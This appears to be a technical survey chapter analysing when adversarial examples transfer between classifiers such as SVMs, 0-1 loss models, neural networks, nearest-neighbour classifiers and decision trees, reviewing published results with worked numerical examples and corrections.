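The detectors performed poorly even before any attack, scoring between 0.47 and 0.63 on macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives both classes equal weight. Guessing would score about 0.50. A model that barely beats guessing has little accuracy to lose, so a small drop under attack doesn't show that it is robust. For example, an SVM with a simulated quantum kernel fell only from 0.56 to 0.52 under an attack transferred from the small network, but fell to 0.01 under a white-box attack.

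The same study shows how a badly fitted model can create a false asymmetry in transfer. The small network's training had not corrected for the fact that 71% of the data were attacks, and the network labelled 96.6% of inputs as attacks, which left few other predictions for an adversarial example to change. Examples made on the other quantum model, a trained quantum classifier, lowered the network's macro-F1 by only 0.058, while examples made on the network lowered the classifier's by 0.268. These figures made the network look like a much better source and a much tougher target than the classifier. After Islam and Shihavuddin gave the two classes equal weight in training, the drops were 0.242 for the network and 0.211 for the classifier, and the asymmetry disappeared.

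## Two experiments in which simple models do not share adversarial examples

Gradient alignment compares two models along one direction per input, but many changes can make a model mislabel the same image. If any two vulnerable models shared many of these changes, adversarial examples would nearly always transfer between them. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) measured this overlap, then built a data set on which it disappears.

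### Counting adversarial directions

Tramèr and colleagues looked for adversarial directions perpendicular to one another, so that each adds a new dimension. Suppose the loss is roughly linear and an image's label changes after a step of length D along the gradient. A step of length ε in another direction moves at least as far along the gradient if the cosine between that direction and the gradient is at least D/ε. The squared cosines between the gradient and a set of perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so at most (ε/D)² of them can be adversarial. The paper's construction reaches this limit, rounded down to a whole number. With D = 1 and ε = 5, each cosine must be at least 0.2, and the construction gives 25 directions.

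They applied this to two fully connected MNIST networks, a source with two hidden layers and a target with four, using an L2 budget of 5. On average they found 44.28 perpendicular directions per image that fooled the source, and 24.87 of these also fooled the target. The paper's estimate that the shared adversarial space has about 25 dimensions comes from the second figure. Random changes of length 5 within the space spanned by the directions fooled the source 99% of the time and the target 89% of the time.

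The number 25 depends on the perturbation budget and the architecture. By the formula, doubling the budget would quadruple the number of directions on the source. With two convolutional networks, the same method found 15.18 directions on the source, and only 2.24 of them transferred, although a single gradient step transferred 68% of the time. This rate counts only images that both models first labelled correctly and whose altered versions fooled the source.

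Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, found a flaw in the count. Tramèr and colleagues clipped the altered pixels to the range from 0 to 1 before testing each direction, which changes the angles between the directions. In a check on 100 MNIST images, no pair of directions was still exactly perpendicular. Paiton and colleagues' own method keeps the directions perpendicular and the pixels in range. It found fewer than 30 directions for over 95% of MNIST images, but at least 50, the search limit, for every CIFAR-10 image tested. They measured one network at a time, so they give no corrected figure for the shared space. The 89% error on random changes is sounder evidence of overlap, because it doesn't require the directions to be perpendicular.

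On a balanced subset of DREBIN with 1,000 features, Tramèr and colleagues changed up to 10 features at a time, using separate groups of features as the directions. They found 42 successful groups per app on average, of which 22 also fooled the second network. Changing 10 random features did not raise the error above its level on clean apps, so the attack's success depended on which features were changed. They did not check that the altered apps would still work.

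### Distances between decision boundaries

Those counts all compare networks with other networks. To include linear models, Tramèr and colleagues measured how far an image must move in a given direction before each model changes its label. The gap between two models' boundaries in that direction is the difference between their distances. For each image, they used the directions towards the nearest test image of another class, an adversarial example, and a random input that the source model assigns to another class.

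The models were logistic regression, a linear SVM and a neural network. On MNIST, the logistic regression boundary was about 4 units from the image in the direction of the nearest image of another class, and the other two models' boundaries were on average less than 1 unit from the logistic regression boundary. For most pairs of models and directions, on both MNIST and DREBIN, the distance between the two models' boundaries was smaller than the distance from the image to the source model's boundary.

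Some of this closeness follows from accuracy alone. Two models that correctly label a 3 and the nearest 7 must both change their label somewhere between the two images. The adversarial direction is more informative because it doesn't lead to a real digit of another class. In that direction, the average distance to one network's boundary was 1.64, and the average gap between that boundary and a second network's was 0.32. When the second network was adversarially trained, the gap grew to 0.63. An attacker who can perturb the image by up to 5 can easily cover the combined distance of 1.64 + 0.63 = 2.27.

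A change just large enough to cross the source model's boundary may not cross the target model's. This could explain why another attack in the paper, which tends to find smaller changes, transferred only 17% of the time between the fully connected networks, while a step along the gradient transferred 95% of the time.

The SVM was an exception when it was the source model. In its adversarial directions, its boundary was much farther from the other models' boundaries. Tramèr and colleagues suspect this is because the SVM is trained to separate each class from the rest, which leads to a different attack. They used the SVM attack from the 2016 grid.

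### Shifting images along the difference of class means

An attacker can also choose a direction without a model. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the 3s and the 7s in MNIST separately, then moved each digit 4 units towards the other class along the difference between the two averages. When the classes are equally large, this is the direction of Σ yᵢxᵢ in the theorem by Vardi and colleagues. A faint "ghost" of the other digit appears in some images, but Tramèr and colleagues consider the correct labels obvious.

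| Model | Accuracy on clean digits | Accuracy on shifted digits |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

The quadratic model's score is a weighted sum of products of pixel pairs, plus a constant. The linear model and the fully connected network did worse than the 50% expected from guessing, so the shift must have pushed many digits towards the wrong class.

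On DREBIN, the same kind of shift changed fewer than 10 features on average. It reduced accuracy from over 94% on clean apps to 65% for the linear model and 72% for the network.

The paper also gives a condition under which the shift must fool a classifier on at least some inputs. Let the classifier's score be w · φ(x) + b, where φ turns the image into features. In a network, φ is every layer except the last. The shift moves the features by α times half the difference between the class means in feature space, plus a sideways movement of relative size β. If Δ is the cosine between w and that difference, the condition is that α, counted as positive towards the wrong class, averages at least

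1 + ((1 − Δ)/Δ) · (average of |β|).

The first term covers the distance from a class mean to the midpoint between the means, and the second allows for sideways movement that works against the attack.

The proof by Tramèr and colleagues underestimates the second term. It assumes that the cosine between w and the sideways direction is at most 1 − Δ, but this cosine can be as large as √(1 − Δ²). For example, the vector (0.6, 0.8) has a cosine of 0.6 with the first axis and 0.8 with the second, while the proof's bound for the second would be 0.4. For the quadratic model, where Δ is 0.51, the factor in front of |β| should be 1.69 instead of 0.96. Tramèr and colleagues report that the quadratic model and the fully connected network met the published condition, but these models may not meet the corrected one. The accuracies in the table were measured, so they do not depend on the proof.

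### The XOR data set

Two accurate but vulnerable models do not always share adversarial examples. These results seemed to suggest that they must, and Tramèr and colleagues stated this as a hypothesis and built a counterexample to it.

They started with a linear and a quadratic model that tell 3s from 7s. On ordinary images, each was over 98% accurate, and more than 60% of the adversarial examples made with perturbations of L2 length 4 transferred between them. They then allowed negative pixel values and changed two central pixels to have the same sign in every 7 and opposite signs in every 3. This pattern follows XOR ("exclusive or"), a logical function that depends on whether two values differ.

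The two pixels, a and b, are each 1 or −1. The pair (a, b) is (1, 1) or (−1, −1) for a 7, and (1, −1) or (−1, 1) for a 3. A linear model that used only these pixels would compute the score pa + qb + c. Both kinds of 7 score above zero only if p + q + c and −p − q + c are positive, which makes their sum, 2c, positive. Both kinds of 3 score below zero only if p − q + c and −p + q + c are negative, which makes their sum, also 2c, negative. No linear model can meet both requirements. A quadratic model can use the product ab, which is 1 for every 7 and −1 for every 3.

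Now let u stand for the evidence from the pen strokes, say 2 for a typical 7 and −2 for a typical 3. Suppose the linear model's score is u, the quadratic model's score is u + 10ab, and both label an image 7 if the score is positive. These are the scores for a 7 with a = b = 1:

| Change to the image | Linear score | Quadratic score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2, labelled 7 | 12, labelled 7 |
| Lower u by 4 | −2, labelled 3 | 8, labelled 7 |
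| Flip the sign of b | 2, labelled 7 | −8, labelled 3 |
| Both changes | −2, labelled 3 | −12, labelled 3 |

Tramèr and colleagues report the same pattern for their trained models. Ordinary gradient-based adversarial examples fooled only the linear model, a sign change in the central pixels fooled only the quadratic model, and fooling both models required both changes. They describe the second attack as flipping the sign of the two pixels, but flipping both would leave their product unchanged, so the attack must flip only one.

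In the small example, a gradient step would not reveal this weakness. Starting from a = b = 1, the step lowers both pixels equally, so as the step grows, their product falls to zero and then rises again without becoming negative. The quadratic model would look robust to anyone who tested it only this way.

The class-mean shift fails on the quadratic model for a related reason. Each central pixel is positive as often as negative in both classes, so the pattern does not appear in the class means, and the shift does not change it.

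The counterexample refutes the hypothesis as a general rule, but the pattern is artificial, so Tramèr and colleagues ask whether any real data set has the same effect. Very low transfer does occur on other tasks. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) reports a transfer rate of 0.6% between two image networks. This rate is the target's total error on the adversarial examples, so almost none of them can have transferred. But the two networks had different designs, so the result does not show whether transfer can also fail between models of the same form.

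### Training on the number of mistakes

*On the transferability of adversarial examples between convex and 01 loss models* (Xue, Xie and Roshan, 2020) compares two linear classifiers trained on different losses. One was an SVM, which minimises the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − ys), where y is the label (+1 or −1) and s is the score. The other minimised the 0-1 loss, which is the number of training mistakes.

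The hinge loss and the 0-1 loss can be lowest at different boundaries when the data include outliers, which are points far from the rest of their class. Suppose one boundary misclassifies a single outlier with ys = −5, and another misclassifies two points with ys = −1 each. The total hinge losses on these mistakes are 6 and 4, so training an SVM would select the second boundary, other things being equal. The first boundary has the lower 0-1 loss, because it makes one mistake instead of two.

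The number of mistakes has no useful gradient, so Xue and colleagues trained the second model by trial and error. They started with random weights. In each of 1,000 iterations on CIFAR-10, they took a random subset of the training data and picked 128 of the 3,072 weights. They tried changing each of those weights by 0.17 and kept the one change that removed the most mistakes.

The third model was a small network with 20 hidden units, trained in the usual way. Xue and colleagues attacked the network with FGSM and the linear models with the equivalent step along the signs of their weights. The table gives accuracies in percent for the first two classes of each data set, which are aeroplanes and cars in CIFAR-10 (ε = 0.0625) and the digits 0 and 1 in MNIST (ε = 0.3):

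| Data | Source of the examples | SVM | 0-1 linear model | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None (clean images) | 82.2 | 81.1 | 88.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVM | 0 | 41.3 | 0.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0-1 linear model | 76 | 0.8 | 86 |
| CIFAR-10 | Network | 0 | 43.5 | 0.4 |
| MNIST | None (clean images) | 100 | 99.9 | 100 |
| MNIST | SVM | 11.9 | 8.1 | 40.4 |
| MNIST | 0-1 linear model | 97 | 0 | 98.5 |
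| MNIST | Network | 25.5 | 16.1 | 31 |

Xue and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples do not transfer effectively between the two kinds of loss on CIFAR-10, and that they transfer better on MNIST. Each of these claims holds for only one direction of transfer.

On CIFAR-10, the SVM's examples cut the 0-1 model's accuracy from 81.1% to 41.3%, and the network's cut it to 43.5%. Both are below the 50% expected from guessing. On 2,000 test images, a classifier that guessed would rarely score more than 2 or 3 points away from 50%, so the changes must have pushed images towards the wrong class. The SVM's examples produced an error of 58.7% on the 0-1 model, about 59% of its white-box error. Transfer to the 0-1 model was weaker than transfer between the SVM and the network, but still substantial.

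Transfer from the 0-1 model was much weaker. Its CIFAR-10 examples lowered the SVM's accuracy by only 6.2 points and the network's by 2.7. Its MNIST examples lowered them by 3 and 1.5 points, but the SVM's MNIST examples fooled the 0-1 model even more often than they fooled the SVM. Transfer from the SVM to the 0-1 model was therefore better on MNIST than on CIFAR-10, but transfer in the other direction was not. The budget was also nearly five times as large on MNIST, which could account for some of that improvement.

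Xue and colleagues also trained a network on the 0-1 loss, but their white-box attack on it was too weak to be a useful comparison. On CIFAR-10, this network was 66.9% accurate on adversarial examples made against it and 63.7% on those made against the ordinary network.

### Outliers, tied solutions and random weights

Xue and colleagues explain the results by outliers. CIFAR-10 probably has many images that a linear model misclassifies badly, which would pull the SVM's boundary away from the 0-1 model's. The digits 0 and 1 are easy to separate, so on MNIST the two boundaries should be similar and the 0-1 model's adversarial examples should fool the SVM. However, the SVM labelled 97% of them correctly.

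Xue and colleagues also set every CIFAR-10 pixel to 0 or 1, to make the images more like MNIST. Transfer did not improve, and the 0-1 model's accuracy on the SVM's adversarial examples rose from 41.3% to 73.9%. They take this as support for the outlier explanation, but it is evidence only against the idea that the distribution of pixel values caused the difference.

A second explanation is that the 0-1 loss has many equally good solutions. Any boundary that separates the training data perfectly has a loss of zero, and the search can stop at the first one it reaches. *Robust binary classification with the 01 loss* (Xue, Xie and Roshan, 2020) reports simulations on separable data in which the 0-1 boundary lay close to one class, while the SVM's lay midway between the two. The first round of a substitute attack reduced the 0-1 model's accuracy from 100% to 50% but left the SVM's at 100%. A boundary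 this close to the data would also explain why the SVM's adversarial examples on MNIST fooled the 0-1 model so easily.

The best evidence for this explanation comes from using one 0-1 model as a substitute for another. The two models gave the same label to most clean images, but adversarial examples made against the substitute hardly affected the target, even when both models had started from the same random seed. Both models had the same loss, so outliers can't explain why the examples failed to transfer.

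Training one weight at a time probably makes the problem worse. If each of the 1,000 iterations changes one weight, at least 2,072 of the 3,072 CIFAR-10 weights stay at their random starting values. The earlier version of the algorithm could make several changes per iteration, so the true number may be lower. On MNIST, some pixels at the edge are black in every training image. Their weights don't affect the number of mistakes, so nothing in training corrects them. An SVM gives such pixels a weight of zero, so changing the pixels doesn't affect its score.

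Random weights can make transfer asymmetric, as a hypothetical pair of linear models shows. The first is an SVM with 3,072 weights of size 0.01, and the second has the same weights plus a random 0.1 or −0.1 at each pixel. With ε = 0.0625, the SVM's adversarial examples shift its own score by 0.0625 × 3,072 × 0.01 = 1.92. They shift the second model's score by about the same amount, give or take 0.35, because the random parts mostly cancel. The second model's examples shift its own score by 19.2. However, the random part determines the sign of every weight in the second model, so the signs of its perturbations are random relative to the SVM's weights, and its examples typically shift the SVM's score by only about 0.03. If a typical score is 1, the SVM's examples fool both models, but the second model's examples do not fool the SVM.

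The random part of the weights would also differ between training runs, and the accuracy figures suggest that the runs did differ. On all ten CIFAR-10 classes, a single 0-1 model was 30.7% accurate, while a vote among 32 of them was 39.7% accurate. Voting raised the SVM's accuracy only from 39.9% to 40.2%.

A follow-up study also suggests that the training method affects transfer. In *Towards adversarial robustness with 01 loss neural networks*, Xue, Xie and Roshan (2020) compared their 0-1 network with a binarised network, whose hidden units also output only +1 or −1 but which is trained with an approximate gradient. They attacked both through a substitute model, using the same two CIFAR-10 classes. At ε = 0.125, the binarised network's accuracy was close to 0%, like an ordinary network's, while the 0-1 network's was 40%. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.125 did not affect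 any of these networks.

Xue and colleagues suggest that "perhaps" the optimisation method made the difference. The binarised network also restricts its weights to two values and does not minimise the number of mistakes, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the loss from that of the training method. A better test would train a linear model on the hinge loss with the same trial-and-error search and the same random starting weights. If its examples also failed to fool an ordinary SVM, the search would be the cause rather than the loss. A second test could keep the 0-1 loss but start the search from the SVM's weights.

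Whatever the cause, the 0-1 model and the SVM are an exception, on real data, to the hypothesis that Tramèr and colleagues refuted with the XOR pattern. Both models are linear, were trained on the same photographs, reached similar accuracy, and fail almost completely on their own adversarial examples, yet the SVM correctly labels 76% of those made to fool the 0-1 model. Adversarial examples therefore do not necessarily transfer between two models just because both are vulnerable.

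## Why nearest-neighbour classifiers resist examples made on networks

The nearest-neighbour classifier probably resisted examples made on networks in the 2016 grid because it uses distances between whole images. Much of the adversarial change made to an image using a network alters all of those distances equally.

### When a change flips the label

Suppose a nearest-neighbour classifier with k = 1 labels an image x correctly because the closest training image, z, belongs to the right class. Let z′ be a training image from another class. A change d brings x closer to z′ than to z if

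‖x + d − z′‖² < ‖x + d − z‖².

When we expand both sides, ‖d‖² appears on each and cancels, which leaves

2 d · (z′ − z) > ‖x − z′‖² − ‖x − z‖².

Only the component of d in the direction from z to z′ affects which of these two training images is closer. Suppose x is 6 units from z and 8 from z′, and the two training images are 9 apart. The right-hand side is then 64 − 36 = 28, so d needs a component of more than 28 / (2 × 9) ≈ 1.56 in that direction.

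An FGSM change of 0.25 in all 784 pixels has a length of 7, so its cosine with z′ − z must be at least 0.22. A random change of the same length typically has a cosine of 0.036, so its component along z′ − z is 0.25, about a sixth of the required size.

A sign step also wastes most of its length. Suppose z and z′ differ by a full step from black to white at 81 pixels, which puts them 9 apart, and are identical at the other 703. Changing those 703 pixels doesn't affect which of the two is closer to x. To make x closer to z′ than to z, the FGSM change must move at least 69 of the 81 pixels in the right direction. If x is also almost purely black and white, and the attack keeps pixel values between 0 and 1, even 81 correct signs aren't quite enough, because x already matches z′ at about 26 of those pixels and they can't move any closer.

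Moving x closer to a training image of another class than to z may not change the label, because another image of the correct class may then be the closest. *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* (2019) describes the exact requirement. Each training image has a Voronoi cell, the region of inputs closer to it than to any other training image. The size of the smallest change that flips the label is the distance from x to the nearest cell of another class. Although the attacker has thousands of these cells to choose from, a change made on a network isn't aimed at any of them.

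The condition may also explain why adversarial examples made on one nearest-neighbour model in 2016 fooled that model more often than they fooled others trained on separate sets of digits. The direction z′ − z depends on a particular pair of stored images, and a model trained on a separate set stores different pairs.

### Network examples tried on nearest neighbours

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, built a data set in which the wasted part of the change is easy to see. The two classes are concentric circles with radii of 1 and 3, each with 1,000 training points. The circles lie in a plane inside a space with many more dimensions, and every training point is 0 in all the extra coordinates. The extra coordinates of z′ − z are therefore also 0, so changing an input's extra coordinates cannot affect a nearest-neighbour classifier. A network also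 has weights for these coordinates, but they keep their random starting values because the training inputs there are always 0, much like the edge-pixel weights of the 0-1 model.

When Khoury and Hadfield-Menell placed two circles of data, one per class, in spaces with more dimensions, their networks became easier to attack, but a nearest-neighbour classifier labelled the same adversarial examples almost perfectly. This illustrates the mechanism well but tests transfer only weakly. The midpoint between the circles is 1 unit from each, so with this many training points, hardly any change shorter than 1 could fool the nearest-neighbour classifier, whichever model was used to make the change.

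On MNIST, they attacked an ordinary network and the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, using many small steps under an L-infinity budget. The nearest-neighbour classifier did much better than the ordinary network on examples made on that network. With a budget of 0.5, the adversarially trained network misclassified every example made on it, while the nearest-neighbour classifier was still 78% accurate on them. A budget of 0.5 is enough to turn any image a uniform grey, so following the network's gradient was evidently a poor way to find changes that fool a nearest-neighbour classifier.

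Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, also tested random noise. For each image, they computed changes on a substitute model with several gradient attacks, then looked for the smallest multiple of each change that fooled the target. The table gives accuracy with an L2 budget of 1.5, and the size of change at which half of the images were wrong:

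| Attack | Nearest neighbour: accuracy | Nearest neighbour: median size | Ordinary network: accuracy | Ordinary network: median size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 96.9% | – | 99.1% | – |
| Gaussian noise | 91% | never reached | 96% | 5.2 |
| Transferred changes | 90% | 5.4 | 14% | 1.1 |
| Best of all L2 attacks | 53% | 1.5 | 8% | 1.1 |

Within the length budget of 1.5, transferred changes did barely more damage to the nearest-neighbour classifier than noise. At a length of 5.4, transferred changes fooled it on half of the images, while noise never fooled it on that many at any length.

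These figures give a rough estimate of how closely the transferred changes align with the ones the classifier is sensitive to. A well-aimed change needs a length of about 1.5 and a transferred one needs 5.4, so the cosine between them is about 1.5 / 5.4 = 0.28. This is probably somewhat too high, because it compares medians and uses the best of several transferred attacks. A random direction, with a cosine of 0.036, would need a length of about 42. The distance from an all-black image to an all-white one is only 28, which is consistent with the failure of random noise to fool the classifier. The cosine for the substitute's changes is therefore about eight times that of a random direction, but still too low for a small change to transfer.

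### Kernel and network substitutes

If examples made on networks fail because they are poorly aimed at the target, examples made on a model more like the target should transfer better. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, compared a kernel classifier and a neural network as substitutes for nearest-neighbour classifiers with k = 1. The kernel classifier was the same smoothed version of nearest neighbours that supplied gradients in the grid. The network was convolutional for MNIST and had two hidden layers for the other data. The attacker started with some seed data, queried the target for labels in two rounds of the method from the hosted-classifier attacks, and made FGSM examples on the substitute.

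The three data sets were Halfmoon, an artificial set of points in two crescents, the 1s and 7s from MNIST, and Abalone, where the task is to tell from seven physical measurements whether a shellfish is older than 10.5 years. The last two columns show how often each substitute gave the same label as the target on clean test data:

| Data set | Input coordinates | Training points | Kernel substitute | Network substitute |
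|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfmoon | 2 | 2,000 | 95.5% | 94.4% |
| MNIST, 1s and 7s | 784 | 2,000 | 99.3% | 99.1% |
| Abalone | 7 | 500 | 72.6% | 68.6% |

Wang and colleagues plot accuracy against the size of the change to the input. Examples from the kernel substitute lowered accuracy more than those from the network, and both lowered it less than white-box attacks that used the target's own training data.

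On MNIST, both substitutes matched about 99% of the target's labels and were 98.9% accurate on the test digits, so the difference can't come from how well they imitated those labels. The kernel classifier has the advantage because its gradient mainly reflects the closest training images of each class and so points nearly along z′ − z. The direction is still somewhat off because the substitute stores the attacker's images rather than the target's.

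Pictures of the altered 1s are consistent with this account. With an L2 change of 3, the kernel attacks added a faint horizontal stroke or the shadow of a 7, while the network attack altered many pixels across the image. Wang and colleagues give the example of a pixel that is dark in most 1s and most 7s. Brightening it moves the image away from both classes, so the nearest neighbour may stay the same.

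They also note that at this size, the effective attacks made the true class ambiguous even to people. Part of the kernel substitute's advantage at large sizes may therefore come from turning 1s into something close to real 7s.

The argument about wasted pixels applies less to the other two data sets. In a plane, two random directions have a typical cosine of about 0.7, so a change usually lies partly along the direction that affects the classifier. On Abalone, neither substitute imitated the target well, and the kernel classifier was only 61.3% accurate on the test data.

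### Attacks aimed at the nearest-neighbour classifier

The low transfer rates are weak evidence that a nearest-neighbour classifier can resist an attacker who knows its training data. Schott and colleagues found that, at an L2 size of 1.5, its accuracy was 90% under transferred changes and 53% under the best attack for each image. At an L-infinity size of 0.3, the figures were 78% and 22%.

The simplest white-box attack in Wang and colleagues' study moves x straight towards the closest training image with a different label, although the printed formula has the wrong sign and would move x away from it. Moving x along z′ − z is shorter. In the worked example, x becomes equally distant from z and z′ after 1.56 units in that direction, compared with 2.06 units straight towards z′.

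*Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models* (Sitawarin and Wagner, 2020) presents a stronger attack that also works for larger k. The attack picks a few of the closest training images from the correct class and a few from another class. It then uses gradient descent to search for a small change that puts the image within a threshold distance of the second group but outside that distance from the first. The threshold is the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour. Both the threshold and the chosen images become outdated as the image changes, so the attack updates them every 20 steps. It also repeats the search from several starting points.

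They tested it on 200 images of 3s and 5s, with 1,000 training images of each digit. For comparison, they ran their own earlier attack and one by Yang and colleagues, which finds the true minimum for k = 1 but only an approximation for larger k. These are the average L2 sizes of the changes:

| k | Yang and colleagues | Sitawarin and Wagner's earlier attack | Sitawarin and Wagner's new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
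| 1 | 2.48 | 3.43 | 2.75 |
| 3 | 2.99 | 3.91 | 2.97 |
| 5 | 3.25 | 3.98 | 3.09 |

For k = 1, the exact calculation took 30 hours and the new attack took about 5 minutes. An exact attack quickly becomes impractical as k grows, because it has to consider every set of k training images that could be the nearest ones. *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* (2019) explains that a classifier with n training points divides the input space into as many as "n choose k" regions. With 2,000 images, that is 2,000 regions for k = 1 and up to about 265 trillion for k = 5.

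On all ten digits, with k = 5, the new attack needed an average change of 2.19 to fool the nearest-neighbour classifier. An ordinary network failed after a change of 1.40 and an adversarially trained one after 2.83, so by this measure the nearest-neighbour classifier's robustness is between the two. The earlier attack had needed 3.32 and failed on 3% of the images, which would have made the nearest-neighbour classifier look like the most robust of the three.

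Real robustness explains some, but not most, of the nearest-neighbour classifier's resistance to transferred examples. In the table from Schott and colleagues, the classifier withstood direct attacks about 1.4 times as large as the network did (1.5 compared with 1.1). For transferred changes, the ratio was almost 5 (5.4 compared with 1.1).

Hagai and Weiss (2024), in *On Adversarial Training And The 1 Nearest Neighbor Classifier*, compared a nearest-neighbour classifier with 69 adversarially trained models from a public leaderboard. The nearest-neighbour classifier was more robust than almost all of them to changes that differed slightly from the kind used in their training. Adversarially trained networks can be fragile outside the budget and norm they trained with, while a nearest-neighbour classifier is not specialised to either.

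Hagai and Weiss also prove that, under reasonable assumptions, the classifier withstands any small change to its training images. Training images are the easy case because, if x is itself the stored image z, its distance to z is zero, and the flip condition requires a component of half the distance between z and z′. In the worked example that is 4.5, nearly three times the 1.56 required for the unseen image.

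### More neighbours and more data

More training data does not always make a nearest-neighbour classifier more robust. Wang and colleagues prove that if k stays fixed while the training set grows, the distance to the nearest adversarial example shrinks towards zero wherever the same input could belong to either class. The theorem assumes that the data have a smooth density and that the class probabilities change continuously.

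Some neighbours will have the less common label by chance. Suppose that 10% of the points around x have the other label. With k = 1, the attacker needs only one such point nearby, and the chance that 50 nearby points include none is 0.5%. With k = 5, the attacker needs a spot where at least three of the five nearest points have the other label. Fewer than 1 in 100 groups of five have such a majority, but the chance of finding none among 500 separate groups is about 1.4%. As the data become denser, 500 groups fit into an ever smaller region around x.

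The classifier can stay accurate while this happens because most points near x still get the more common label, but an attacker only has to find one nearby point that gets a different label.

A much larger k solves the problem. If k grows at least as fast as √(d · n · log n), where d is the number of input coordinates and n the number of training points, the classifier's robustness approaches that of the best possible classifier, which knows the true probabilities and always picks the more likely class. With so many neighbours voting, each label's share of the vote is close to its true probability everywhere, so no isolated regions with the wrong label remain.

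Such a k is rarely practical, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Leaving out the theorem's constant factor, the formula gives about 174 neighbours for Halfmoon. For the 1s and 7s it gives about 3,450, more than the 2,000 images in the training set. The smaller values people use add much less robustness. In Sitawarin and Wagner's test, going from k = 1 to k = 5 raised the required change only from 2.75 to 3.09.

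The shrinking distance is also a smaller threat on MNIST than the theorem might imply, because most digits have only one plausible label. Wang and colleagues show that a classifier with a fixed k can be robust well inside a region where labels are certain. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove a similar result for k = 1 when the training points cover the classes densely enough.

Instead of using a large k, Wang and colleagues kept k = 1 and removed training points until no two with different labels were within a chosen distance of each other. They kept the points whose labels the surrounding data clearly supported. On Halfmoon and Abalone, this classifier was more robust than standard 1-nearest-neighbour against both white-box and transferred attacks. On MNIST, where the data are sparse for the number of dimensions, it did slightly worse than the standard classifier against small changes to the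 images.

### Examples made on nearest-neighbour classifiers

An attack on a nearest-neighbour classifier pushes an image towards real images of another class. Any accurate classifier must change its label somewhere along the way, so examples made with large enough steps should transfer to almost any classifier. This transfer would be uninteresting, because the image would really have changed class.

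The smallest changes that fool a nearest-neighbour classifier, however, may transfer poorly even without a mismatch of gradients. In the worked example, x becomes as close to z′ as to its own nearest neighbour after moving 2.06 of the 8 units towards z′, about a quarter of the way. This happens early because x is an unseen image that starts 6 units from that neighbour. A classifier whose boundary lies about halfway to z′ would still give the original label.

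The measurements do not establish why nearest-neighbour classifiers resist examples made on networks. In the grid from Papernot and colleagues, the network resisted most of the examples made on the nearest-neighbour classifier, but these examples all used the same perturbation size.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also tested whether examples made on the nearest-neighbour classifier would fool the adversarially trained network. At each step, their attack found the current image's nearest neighbours and moved the image away from those in its true class and towards the rest. The resulting images fooled the nearest-neighbour classifier but not the network. They conclude that the two models make distinct errors and that combining them might help.

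This result is hard to generalise, because the network had been trained to resist changes of up to 0.3 per pixel and an ordinary network might have failed. Some of the images had also begun to look like other digits. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell describe one that most people would call an 8, but the network labelled it 0 with a confidence of 0.91. They argue that keeping the old label for such an image is as much a mistake as being fooled by an ordinary adversarial example. A transfer rate that compares the network's answer with the old label would count the 0 as correct.

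Schott and colleagues likewise found that some of the smallest changes that fooled their nearest-neighbour classifier produced a blend of two digits. To test this direction fairly, researchers would therefore need people to label the altered images. They would also need to make the examples with changes of several sizes and try them, alongside random changes of the same size, on an ordinary network, a linear model and a tree.

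## Decision trees and forests in fraud, intrusion and malware detection

A decision tree compares single features with thresholds, whereas a nearest-neighbour classifier compares whole inputs. This makes the tree easy to fool by accident, which may explain why it was the most vulnerable target in the 2016 grid. Trees and forests are often used for tabular data, such as card transactions, network connections and the properties of program files. Most of the recent tests of transfer to them use such data.

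### How a small change reroutes an input

Changing an input reroutes it through a decision tree if any feature crosses a threshold on its original path. If a path has five tests and the change flips each one independently with probability one half, only (1/2)⁵, or about 3%, of inputs keep their path. A rerouted input can still reach a leaf with the right label. But if the new leaf's label is independent of the old one's and the two classes are equally common, about half of the rerouted inputs get the wrong label.

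Small changes flip fewer tests, and the number depends on how many inputs lie close to each threshold. If features are normally distributed and scaled to a standard deviation of 1, with thresholds at the mean, about 8% of inputs lie within 0.1 of each threshold. A change of 0.1 that always points towards the threshold flips the test for all of these inputs, while a change in a random direction flips it for half of them, or 4% of all inputs. Over a path of ten independent tests, the aimed change reroutes 57% of inputs and the random one 34%.

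Aiming the change at the tree therefore makes it less than twice as effective as a random change, compared with 28 times for a linear model with 784 inputs. A tree doesn't add up its tests, so random shifts can't cancel as they do in a linear model. This makes a transfer rate to a tree hard to interpret without also testing the tree on random noise.

In tabular data, a small budget can also allow a large change to a typical input. If 999 of every 1,000 connections carry up to 1,000 bytes and the other carries a million, the standard deviation is about 31,600 bytes. A change of 0.01 standard deviations is then 316 bytes, almost a third of the ordinary range. Scaling each feature by its full range has the same effect. Li notes that a budget of 0.05 can mean several thousand bytes.

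### Voting and averaging

The vote in a random forest helps against small changes but not against larger ones. In a forest of 101 trees that make independent mistakes, the majority is almost never wrong if a change makes each tree wrong with probability 30%, but it is wrong about 98% of the time if that probability is 60%. Real trees are not independent, because they are trained on overlapping data and rely on many of the same features, so one shift can flip tests in many trees at once. However, each tree is trained on its own random sample and places its thresholds slightly differently, so the forest's score changes in many small steps instead of a few large ones.

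Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, compared forests with XGBoost, a widely used system of boosted trees, which are trained one after another, each to correct the combined score of those before it. They attacked each model directly, so the results measure vulnerability rather than transfer. One attack, ZOO, estimates a gradient by nudging a feature and measuring the change in the model's score. On phishing-website data, XGBoost was 98.1% accurate on clean inputs and averaged 98.0% under ZOO, over budgets from 0 to 0.3 standard deviations. The forest's accuracy fell from 97.7% to an average of 91.5%, which fits the idea that its score is smoother than XGBoost's.

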